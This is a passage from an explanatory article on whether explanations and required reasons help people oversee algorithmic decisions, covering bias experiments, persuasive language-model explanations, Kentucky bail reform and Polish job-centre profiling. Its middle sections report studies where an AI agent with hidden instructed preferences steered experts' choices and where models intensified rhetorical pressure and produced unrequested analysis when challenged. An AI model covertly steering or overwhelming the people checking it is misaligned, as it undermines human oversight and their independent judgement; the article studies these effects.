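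However, people did not get better at choosing which recommendations to override. The less fair they considered the AI, the more of its recommendations they rejected, with right and wrong ones rejected in about the same proportion. Their accuracy was 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences were not significant. The AI alone was right 57% of the time on these biographies.

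Without highlighting, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gendered words roughly halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, but partly because people mistook more of the men for teachers. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted seem to have paid moral attention, since they noticed something troubling and acted on it. But the highlighting showed only that the model used gender, not which of its answers were wrong as a result. Participants therefore became more likely to override the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. A loan officer who distrusts a model because it uses gender could likewise grant more loans to women without getting better at identifying who would repay.

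Schoeffer and colleagues point out that including a sensitive trait such as gender can sometimes make historically disadvantaged groups better off. They cite research in which people changed their minds about removing such traits once they learned that removal could harm these groups. People who judge a model by whether gender appears on the list can therefore reject a fair model as well as accept an unfair one.

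A company could also exploit this way of judging models. Schoeffer and colleagues report that Lakkaraju and Bastani built misleading explanations that hid a model's use of sensitive traits. These explanations listed legitimate-looking inputs that were correlated with those traits. The explanations in the biography experiment were accurate, so people can be misled even when nobody intends it.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

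The participants in the loan and biography experiments were members of the public. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

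About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had a "fair" model that did not. Both models came with an explanation that showed plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. With the generic model, an applicant could get two pluses for being male or two minuses for being female. The researchers also warned the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so this group had both an explanation and a disclosure.

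The professionals were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when a model clearly favored one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see more evidence of reluctance to follow algorithms than of automation bias. But the generic model's limited influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

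The experiment cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone who had a model also had an explanation. Money may also have influenced participants, since most would have earned more by always following the model. This gave them a reason to accept its bias, much as a repayment bonus gave Chan's participants a reason to avoid explanations. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

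The "fair" label could encourage overtrust. The researchers first tried bias-correction software, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both inputs. They told participants that relying on the model ensured they would not discriminate. But the model still used income, which could be a proxy for gender, just as attending a women's college can.

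### Explaining how the model treats groups

A list of factors explains one prediction, but discrimination often becomes visible only across many predictions. The Joint Research Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers directly how fairly the system treats individuals or groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, found that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer.

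Group figures have a weakness too. If the officer learns that the model recommends loans for 45% of women and 60% of men, he knows that it may be underrating some women but not which ones. Goyal and colleagues think their participants may have had this difficulty after the disclosure, because they saw applicants one at a time and could not easily compare them.

The officer could learn more by changing one input and running the file again. In the worked example, replacing the women's college with a mixed one would raise the first applicant's total from −1 to +4 and change the recommendation from "refuse" to "grant". This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, would help only if the officer changed the right input, so the bank might have to choose it for him.

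*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations above two other types for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But more trust would be a disadvantage if the model were biased, so before using counterfactual explanations, the bank should test them with planted discriminatory recommendations.

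## Persuasive explanations written by language models

A bank could also have a language model explain each credit score in prose. Instead of a list of factors, the loan officer would read a paragraph about the baker's unstable income and the high failure rate of small food businesses. Such a paragraph is easier to follow than a heatmap or a bar chart, but it may be an argument for the model's answer rather than an account of how the model reached it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) from faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's actual decision process). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people confidence they should not have.

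In several experiments, people became more confident or more compliant after reading an AI's reasons but did not decide better. In another, analysts repeated an AI's arguments as their own reasons and rarely mentioned the AI. But explanations did help people answer logic questions, probably because they could check the arguments against the text in front of them.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

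Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. The students had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, and earned money for every right answer. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 saw an AI's answers. Of these, 20 saw only the answers, 20 also saw an explanation written by a language model, 20 also saw a heatmap, and 20 also saw the AI's estimated probability for every possible answer. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI got six right and four wrong.

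When the AI was wrong, students who read the written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw probabilities. Students with explanations followed the AI's right answers somewhat more often (84.2% against 75.8%), which partly offset this. Their overall accuracy works out at 57%, compared with 60.5% for students with probabilities and 24.6% for those working alone.

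Each puzzle had eight possible answers, so a student could reject the AI's wrong choice and still pick another wrong panel. The 16.2% therefore does not show how many of the other 83.8% of the wrong answers students followed.

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), it was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its abstract stated that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and removed the word "persuasion" from the text. In the revised statistics, the differences in error correction across the four groups with AI have a p-value of .055. If the type of help made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The result is therefore weak evidence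 of a difference, but it does not show that there is none.

The comparison also has a problem that a larger sample would not solve. The written explanations and the answers they supported came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. The two groups therefore saw different systems' mistakes, and DCNet's may have been easier to spot. DCNet also often spread its probabilities across several answers, so a student who doubted its first answer could see which one came next, whereas the written explanation supported only one answer.

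A smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues better isolated the effect of explanations. In it, 27 students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation.

| | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. These averages combine written explanations with heatmaps, so the rise in confidence may not be due to fluent prose. The explanations did not make students accept more of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted a student's first answer, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

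The third experiment had the opposite result. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were again right six times out of ten.

| Help with the logic questions | Right AI answers followed | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
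| Answer and explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They also corrected the most errors, but the evidence for this is less certain because the paper reports the same test result for error correction as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

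One possible reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. A student who reads that an argument confuses a cause with a correlation can check the argument. With a visual puzzle, she has to turn a description such as "the inner shape rotates" back into a picture. But the model, the explanations and the probabilities also differed between the experiments. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor warning of its errors. The bank could not assume from these results that either a probability or a written explanation would help its officer more.

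### How fluency can cause overtrust

A colleague's clear and detailed explanation is some evidence that she knows the subject, because people usually find it hard to explain a subject they don't know. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so someone who judges it as they would judge a colleague will trust it too much.

Suppose *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *r* the share of its right answers that come with a convincing explanation, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that do. The probability that a convincingly explained answer is right is

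*p* × *r* ÷ [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*].

If the bank's model is right in 80% of cases, and its explanations are convincing for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, then an answer with a convincing explanation is right 81% of the time (0.76 ÷ 0.94). Reading a convincing explanation should therefore make the officer only one percentage point more confident. If he becomes 95% sure, he overtrusts the model by 14 points. But if he checks each explanation against the file, and 90% of the explanations for right answers pass but only 20% of those for wrong answers do, then an answer whose explanation passes is right 95% of the time, and he is justified in being 95% sure.

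Other experiments are consistent with this account. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasively a language model explained an AI's predictions. On average, the explanations made people rely more on the AI, but they did not improve people's accuracy or the calibration of their confidence. People took longer over the persuasive explanations, so they had not skipped the text. Fewer of them outperformed the AI than in the groups given a neutral explanation or none.

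In a field experiment, evaluators screened entries to a competition for social projects run through MIT Solve. Some saw only a language model's recommendations, while others also saw an explanation. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the recommendations alone improved decision quality, while those with explanations did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that evaluators followed the AI in rejecting promising projects and in approving ones that human experts considered poor. The experiment measured quality by agreement with experts, who can also be wrong about which projects will succeed.

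### Analysts who adopted an agent's preferences

All these experiments measured success against a right answer, but many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested how far an AI influences experts in such cases. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

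Participants had to make four analytical choices before their final recommendation. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice and for the final recommendation, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and put this preference in instructions hidden from participants. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

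Participants chose the agent's favoured option in 86% of analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. As IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports, participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed with them. Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected people from the influence.

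The coin toss had no statistically significant effect on the final recommendation. But the agent's four analytical preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent could influence a conclusion through the technical choices that lead to it, even if its direct advice on the conclusion had little effect.

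Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not overreliance and may even have been sensible. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that people with AI finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. An analyst who has just watched the agent write good code has some reason to respect its opinion on methods, but less reason to let it settle questions of value, such as whether the cooperative should care more about land or money.

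The study's sample was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. However, the main effect is so large that neither problem is likely to explain it.

### Reasons written after the advice

After the task, Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices. Seventy-seven percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Most correctly remembered what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

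Part of this has an innocent explanation. An analyst who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally justify the measure rather than say who suggested it. The agent made honest arguments, and a good argument is still good if a machine made it first. The 15% therefore does not measure how many people were hiding something or had failed to notice the agent's influence.

If a bank collects an officer's reasons after he has seen the model's output, his manager cannot tell from them whether he weighed the points in the model's explanation carefully or copied them in ten seconds. The officer may also sincerely regard the decision as his own, so a high rating for felt responsibility would not show that he had thought independently.

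The problem grows when many officers use the same model. If thirty officers refuse women with employment gaps and give the same reason, a reviewer may think that thirty people reached this view independently. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus if many teams use one model with the same default preferences. This false consensus could also make AI safety reviews less independent, since researchers increasingly use AI for those too.

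The bank could learn more by comparing the officer's reasons with the model's text. A reason that appears in both is weak evidence that he thought about the case. A note that he rang the applicant and learned that the gap was maternity leave is much better evidence, because he could not have got that information from the screen. It would also help if he recorded his reasons before seeing the output, since the bank could then see which ones he kept and which new ones came from the model.

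Anthropic's researchers suggest that an agent ask for the user's view first, or present the strongest arguments for both options. Asking first would not necessarily make people keep their views, since many participants switched after taking a side. But it would record the switch, which most answers collected after the task failed to do. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says the usual assumption is that the agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter. An employer would need records from before and after the advice to test that assumption on its own staff.

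### Moral advice with and without arguments

The analysts' choices were mainly technical, but an AI's arguments can also change moral judgements. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups and gave them 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered without influence. Another answered on a video call with actors who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard what they believed was an AI. It gave one group only an answer, and gave the other an answer with one or two sentences of moral reasoning. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors and the supposed AI chose the option that most people would normally reject.

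The AI was in fact a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played at the right moments. This kept the advice the same for everyone, but nobody could question the AI or ask it to elaborate. A typical recording appealed to the "principle of double effect", which distinguishes intending a harm from only foreseeing it.

The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from a set of predicted answers, and treated a smaller distance as a sign of more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was large, at 0.8 standard deviations. The difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority was small and not significant.

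The meaning of the score is in some doubt, because the researchers write that the predicted answers came from the group under no influence. In that case a low score should indicate less conformity, not more. Their interviews better fit their own interpretation, that a low score indicates more conformity. People who had heard answers without reasons tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or badly trained, while people who had heard its reasons often described it as knowledgeable about ethics. One person in the second group had considered an action categorically wrong until the AI called the situation ambiguous.

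Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people had only pretended to agree. With the AI that gave reasons, 2.6% differed. Venerina and colleagues conclude that these people had changed their minds. This is plausible, though some may have written the same answer to be consistent, and people have little reason to pretend to agree with a machine. The experiment also did not test whether the change lasted.

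Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found a similar effect in 2023, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. ChatGPT then gave conflicting advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and people's judgements moved towards whichever advice they received, even if they knew that it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated its influence and, as Venerina and colleagues summarise the result, believed that they had judged autonomously. The model is long out of date and its inconsistency is now mostly of historical interest, but the underestimation is still relevant, since a participant in the 2026 experiment who had found the AI's reasons helpful still said, "I felt that the authorship was mine".

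### Better moral thinking, or only persuasion?

A changed judgement could be a sign of moral attention. People often learn that something is wrong because another person gives them a reason, and few people would think less of a loan officer who reconsiders the baker's case after a colleague mentions maternity leave. The reason is just as good if a language model mentions it. On this view, some participants changed their judgements because they evaluated the AI's arguments and agreed with them.

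People seem to agree with whichever side the AI takes. Krügel and colleagues' participants moved towards or away from sacrificing one person depending on the advice, and Anthropic's analysts agreed with a side chosen by coin toss. If someone would have accepted an equally fluent argument for the opposite conclusion, her agreement is poor evidence that she weighed the matter well. She may still have done so, because hard dilemmas have good arguments on both sides and a person who hears only one may reasonably be moved by it.

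An experiment could test whether officers evaluate a language model's arguments or respond to their fluency by varying the quality of the arguments as well as their direction. Some officers would read a sound argument for overriding a refusal, for example that the applicant's employment gap was maternity leave and that she had worked steadily before it. Others would read an equally fluent argument with an obvious flaw, such as a statistic about a different country. If 60% of officers changed their minds after the sound argument and 15% after the flawed one, they were evaluating what they read. If 55% changed their minds after the flawed one, they were mostly responding to the fluency. The researchers could then give the officers a new case without the AI, to see whether they had learned to notice employment gaps for themselves.

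In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which of several AI advisors to consult. They tended to prefer one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision over one that recommended the decision their values favoured. They may have wanted to hear an alternative in terms they accept, which would be a healthy habit. The preference also suggests that a system could persuade someone most effectively by arguing for its own conclusion from that person's values.

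Questionnaires may fail to detect such persuasion. *Annie, Are You Okay?* tested AI agents that argued for a particular outcome and adapted their arguments to personal information about the user. People noticed the personalisation, but their rankings still moved towards the agent's, and they did not rate the agent more trustworthy or competent. A bank that surveyed its officers' trust in the model would see no change, even though their decisions had shifted. The paper recommends that the interface always show which outcome the agent is promoting and whose objective it serves.

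### Models that argue back

When a sceptical officer questions a language model's explanation, the model can respond with more persuasion, which researchers from several business schools call "persuasion bombing". *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes their study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When consultants challenged the AI's analysis, it intensified its case with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the AI also produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had asked for, which could overwhelm the consultants' own judgement.

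Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, one of the researchers, says in an MIT Sloan article that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." She is concerned that oversight depends on a person's ability to test the system's output by asking about it. If questions only produce better arguments for the same output, the people who check it most carefully may be the most persuaded by it.

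Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the study shows so much. The study used GPT-4 from 2023, and he is not sure that the consultants' business problem had a correct answer. He points out that a student might also defend an analysis when a professor challenges it. This is a fair objection, because an adviser should defend a good analysis. The behaviour is harmful only if the model defends wrong answers about as strongly as right ones, and testing that would require problems with known solutions.

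Not all later models defend their answers when challenged. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o nearly always gave in to the imaginary clinician. Challenging a model does not test its answer if the model always defends itself or always gives in. The officer would learn more by asking the model where in the file it found a claim, and then reading that page himself.

### When an explanation makes errors cheap to check

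Several researchers think explanations help if they make mistakes easier to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiments with bonuses are discussed above, treat checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. SmarterArticles reports that across their five studies, with 731 participants, overreliance also depended on how hard the task and the explanation were. Earlier experiments may have found explanations useless because reading them was no easier than solving the problem. *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, similarly argues that an explanation improves a joint decision by a person and an AI only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not allow this.

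The idea can be written as a simple rule. A person who weighs only their own costs will check if

cost of checking < chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of a mistake.

Suppose the bank's model is wrong in 20% of cases, a check would reveal half of its errors, and the officer counts a mistake as 40 minutes of trouble for himself. A check is then worth four minutes of his time (0.2 × 0.5 × 40). He will not spend ten minutes searching the baker's file, but he will spend two minutes if the explanation directs him to the right page. Because the 40 minutes represent the officer's own trouble, the baker's loss enters the calculation only if he cares about her or expects to answer for the decision.

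The account fits the results of Cohen and colleagues fairly well, since their explanations helped with logic questions, where checking was easy, but not with visual puzzles. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues is a more demanding test because it made checking very easy. They gave 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and how certain the AI was. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

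| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Documents: share who opened all of them | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the AI's verdict were not significant, so explanations did not cause detectable overreliance in this study. Only three people opened no documents. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. This contrast supports the view that people check more when checking takes less effort.

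But explanations also led far fewer people to open all the documents. Some seem to have treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence. That did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because many participants noticed when an explanation did not match a document they had opened. Relying on the explanation this way could do harm if it left out the document that mattered. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much overreliance the explanations would have caused if the documents had been unavailable. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, while a loan officer who postpones a decision still has to do the research.

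The people who most needed to check were probably the least likely to do so. Those who trusted the AI more followed it more often (a correlation of 0.43), and said they used its explanations more (0.26) and the documents less (−0.29). Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation between trust and following the AI in each of the three groups, which can hardly be right if the overall correlation is positive. Those three figures average −0.29, the same as the correlation for document use, so they probably belong to that result.

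Trust-adaptive explanations are an attempt to solve this problem. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason had an AI assistant give arguments for its answer when the user's trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. This reduced both overreliance and underreliance among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The result does not fit the strictest version of the verifiability account, because an argument against an answer may not make the answer easier to verify and may only give a trusting person a reason to look again.

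If an officer has accepted forty scores in a row, the bank could use this method to show him the best case for granting the next loan. However, the software would then be choosing which arguments he reads according to his state of mind. This resembles the personalised persuasion in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, though its purpose is different. He should at least know that the software does this. The arguments against an answer would also be fluent, and he would have the same reasons to check them.

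Every sentence in the model's paragraph about the baker may pass a quick check, even though the paragraph omits the reason for her employment gap. An explanation that is easy to verify protects the person deciding from false statements, but it does not make him look for omissions. For that, the model would have to show him the page where she mentions her maternity leave, next to the points it deducted for the gap.

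## Reasons required only for departing from the algorithm

Some public bodies ask staff for reasons only when they override an algorithm. Under such a rule, an officer who finds the maternity leave in the baker's file may still refuse her loan, because only granting it would require a written justification. In Kentucky, bail judges became more lenient after a reform recommended leniency and asked them for a reason when they departed from that recommendation. In Poland, according to an unconfirmed report, job-centre staff almost never changed the category that a computer gave an unemployed person. Neither case isolates the effect of having to give a reason.

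### What Kentucky's judges had to record

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, works out a risk score and phones a judge. The judge then takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they cannot pay. Between 2011 and 2013, the score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. Already having a pending case added seven points, more than any other answer. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the level but not the total.

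In June 2011 House Bill 463, a reform meant to reduce the cost of housing prisoners, directed judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases fell into these two groups, but judges had previously released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. The reform made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Accounts differ on what a judge had to record when departing from the recommendation. According to *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (Kentucky Pretrial Services, 2013), judges could set money bail for these defendants only if they documented a flight risk or a danger to the community. The law itself is narrower. *Pretrial release and bail options* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011) required a written order only when a judge denied release under a scheme that credited defendants with $100 towards bail for each day in jail. Another section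 of the statutes required written reasons for refusing to release people charged with certain drug offences. *Pretrial Release and HB463* (Preston, 2011), a guide for public defenders, lists a similar rule for judges who set aside the reform's limits on bail for minor offences.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that in most cases a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the pretrial officer on the phone. That phrase names a legal ground for setting bail but gives no fact about the defendant to support it. A judge could say it whether or not they had thought hard about the case.

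### Cases on either side of the line

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, treated the reform as a natural experiment, an event that happens to expose similar cases to different treatment. The study covers more than 130,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method did not change. It excludes offences for which the reform had police issue citations instead of making arrests, because those cases would be missing from the data after the reform.

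In the simplest comparison, lenient decisions rose by about 16 percentage points, from 31% to about 47%, among defendants who got the new recommendation, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who did not get it. Judges therefore still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ greatly, so Albright also compared cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, though their predicted risks were almost the same.

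| Estimated jump in lenient decisions at the line | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| After the reform | 12.7 |
| Before the reform | 6.5 |
| Difference | 6.2 |

The recommendation did not exist before the reform, so it cannot have caused the earlier jump. Judges were already hearing "moderate" on one side of the line and "high" on the other, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier jump removes the effects of both differences. Judges were lenient with 16% of defendants who scored 14, so the remaining 6.2 percentage points are a rise of about 40%.

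However, the reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were considering it for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The jump there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% gives a recommendation effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%. A 2024 version of Albright's paper had put the effect for these marginal cases at 50%.

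The range depends heavily on the 80%. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, states that many judges chose not to use the tool before the reform. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the bottom of the range at about zero. But Albright also checked people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points. A judge would learn very little from being told that such a person was low risk, yet the share of lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This makes it hard to attribute the whole change to judges learning the risk level.

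The reform changed the type of bail more than the number of defendants released. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services, releases without money bail rose from 50% to 66%, while overall releases rose by only 5%. Presumably, many of the defendants released without money bail after the reform would have paid it before. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac calculate that releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, compared with an actual rise of 4. They also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

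### Did the recommendation protect judges from blame?

Albright points out that in bail decisions, as in lending, only lenient mistakes are visible, such as releasing someone who then commits a crime. A recommendation to release helps protect the judge's reputation because "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright says in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025).

Albright argues for this mostly by elimination. If a recommendation mattered only as information about risk, it should have changed little, since judges already had the risk level in most cases. Decisions did change, so Albright concludes that the recommendation probably reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes. The supporting examples are anecdotes. Judges in New York told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed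 someone, and the prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Several other explanations remain. Judges may simply have obeyed a law under which they "shall" release these defendants. They may also have taken the law as guidance on what was fair, or worried about appeals, which Preston urged defence lawyers to bring "often and early". The study measured bail decisions, but not how much blame judges expected or how responsible they felt.

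The study also cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of having to give a reason for departing from it. Both began on the same day and applied to the same defendants, and neither applied to high-risk cases. The estimated 30% to 40% is therefore the effect of the two together. Albright's model cannot separate them either, because it assumes that judges stand to lose only reputation and so leaves out the effort of writing an explanation. In a more recent abstract, Albright no longer mentions blame and says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort.

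Saying two words on the phone takes almost no effort, so effort alone probably explains little of the rise. The drug offences that required written reasons could provide a test. If effort matters, lenient decisions should have risen more for those offences than for others with the same risk scores. The test would be imperfect, because the law also treated drug defendants differently in other ways.

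### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles after a computer-based interview, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in the third, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

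Staff reportedly changed the computer's choice in only 0.58% of cases. This figure is unconfirmed, and even if correct, it would be hard to interpret without knowing how much justification a change required and how much time staff had for each person.

Staff could also influence a profile without overriding it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how counsellors asked open questions and then selected a predefined answer in the software. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A counsellor who thought a single mother needed more help could have picked a different obstacle, and the records would have shown an unaltered profile. The loan officers Westover interviewed worked in a system with the same weakness, and some of their colleagues had manipulated the data they entered.

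Overtrust would not easily explain why overrides were rare in Poland, because many job centres had a low opinion of the system. In the government's evaluation, 44% called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Staff who disliked the profiles but seldom changed them would have left little evidence of their disagreement, so a ministry that looked only at the override rate could have concluded that nearly every profile was right.

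The people being profiled could not easily object either. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices from them, to keep them from manipulating the result. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices, called for a right to appeal against the profile.

Pressure to end the system came from outside the interviews. Unemployed people complained under administrative law, and Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Commissioner objected mainly on the formal ground that an act of parliament should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then decided to scrap profiling. The power to override the algorithm may have helped some individuals, but it did not fix the system for everyone else.

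### What it costs to disagree

The loan officer's position can be described with a simple sum:

expected cost = time spent writing + chance of a visible mistake × trouble it causes.

Suppose the algorithm recommends refusing the baker, but the officer thinks there is an 80% chance she would repay. Justifying a departure from the recommendation would take him ten minutes. If he grants the loan and she defaults, the bank will notice and he expects two hours of trouble. If he refuses and she would have repaid, there is a one-in-four chance that her complaint exposes the mistake. If it does, he expects only one hour of trouble, because he can say he followed the algorithm.

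The chance of a visible mistake is 20% either way (0.2 if he grants the loan, and 0.8 × 0.25 if he refuses). Under a rule that requires reasons only for overrides, refusing takes him 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, and granting the loan takes 10 + 0.2 × 120 = 34 minutes. The last column of the table shows how sure he would have to be that she would repay before granting the loan took him less time than refusing.

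| When the bank requires reasons | Cost of refusing | Cost of granting | How sure he must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 12 minutes | 34 minutes | 96% |
| Never | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 89% |
| Every decision | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 89% |
| Refusals only | 22 minutes | 24 minutes | 81% |
| Every decision, with equal blame for either mistake | 34 minutes | 34 minutes | 80% |

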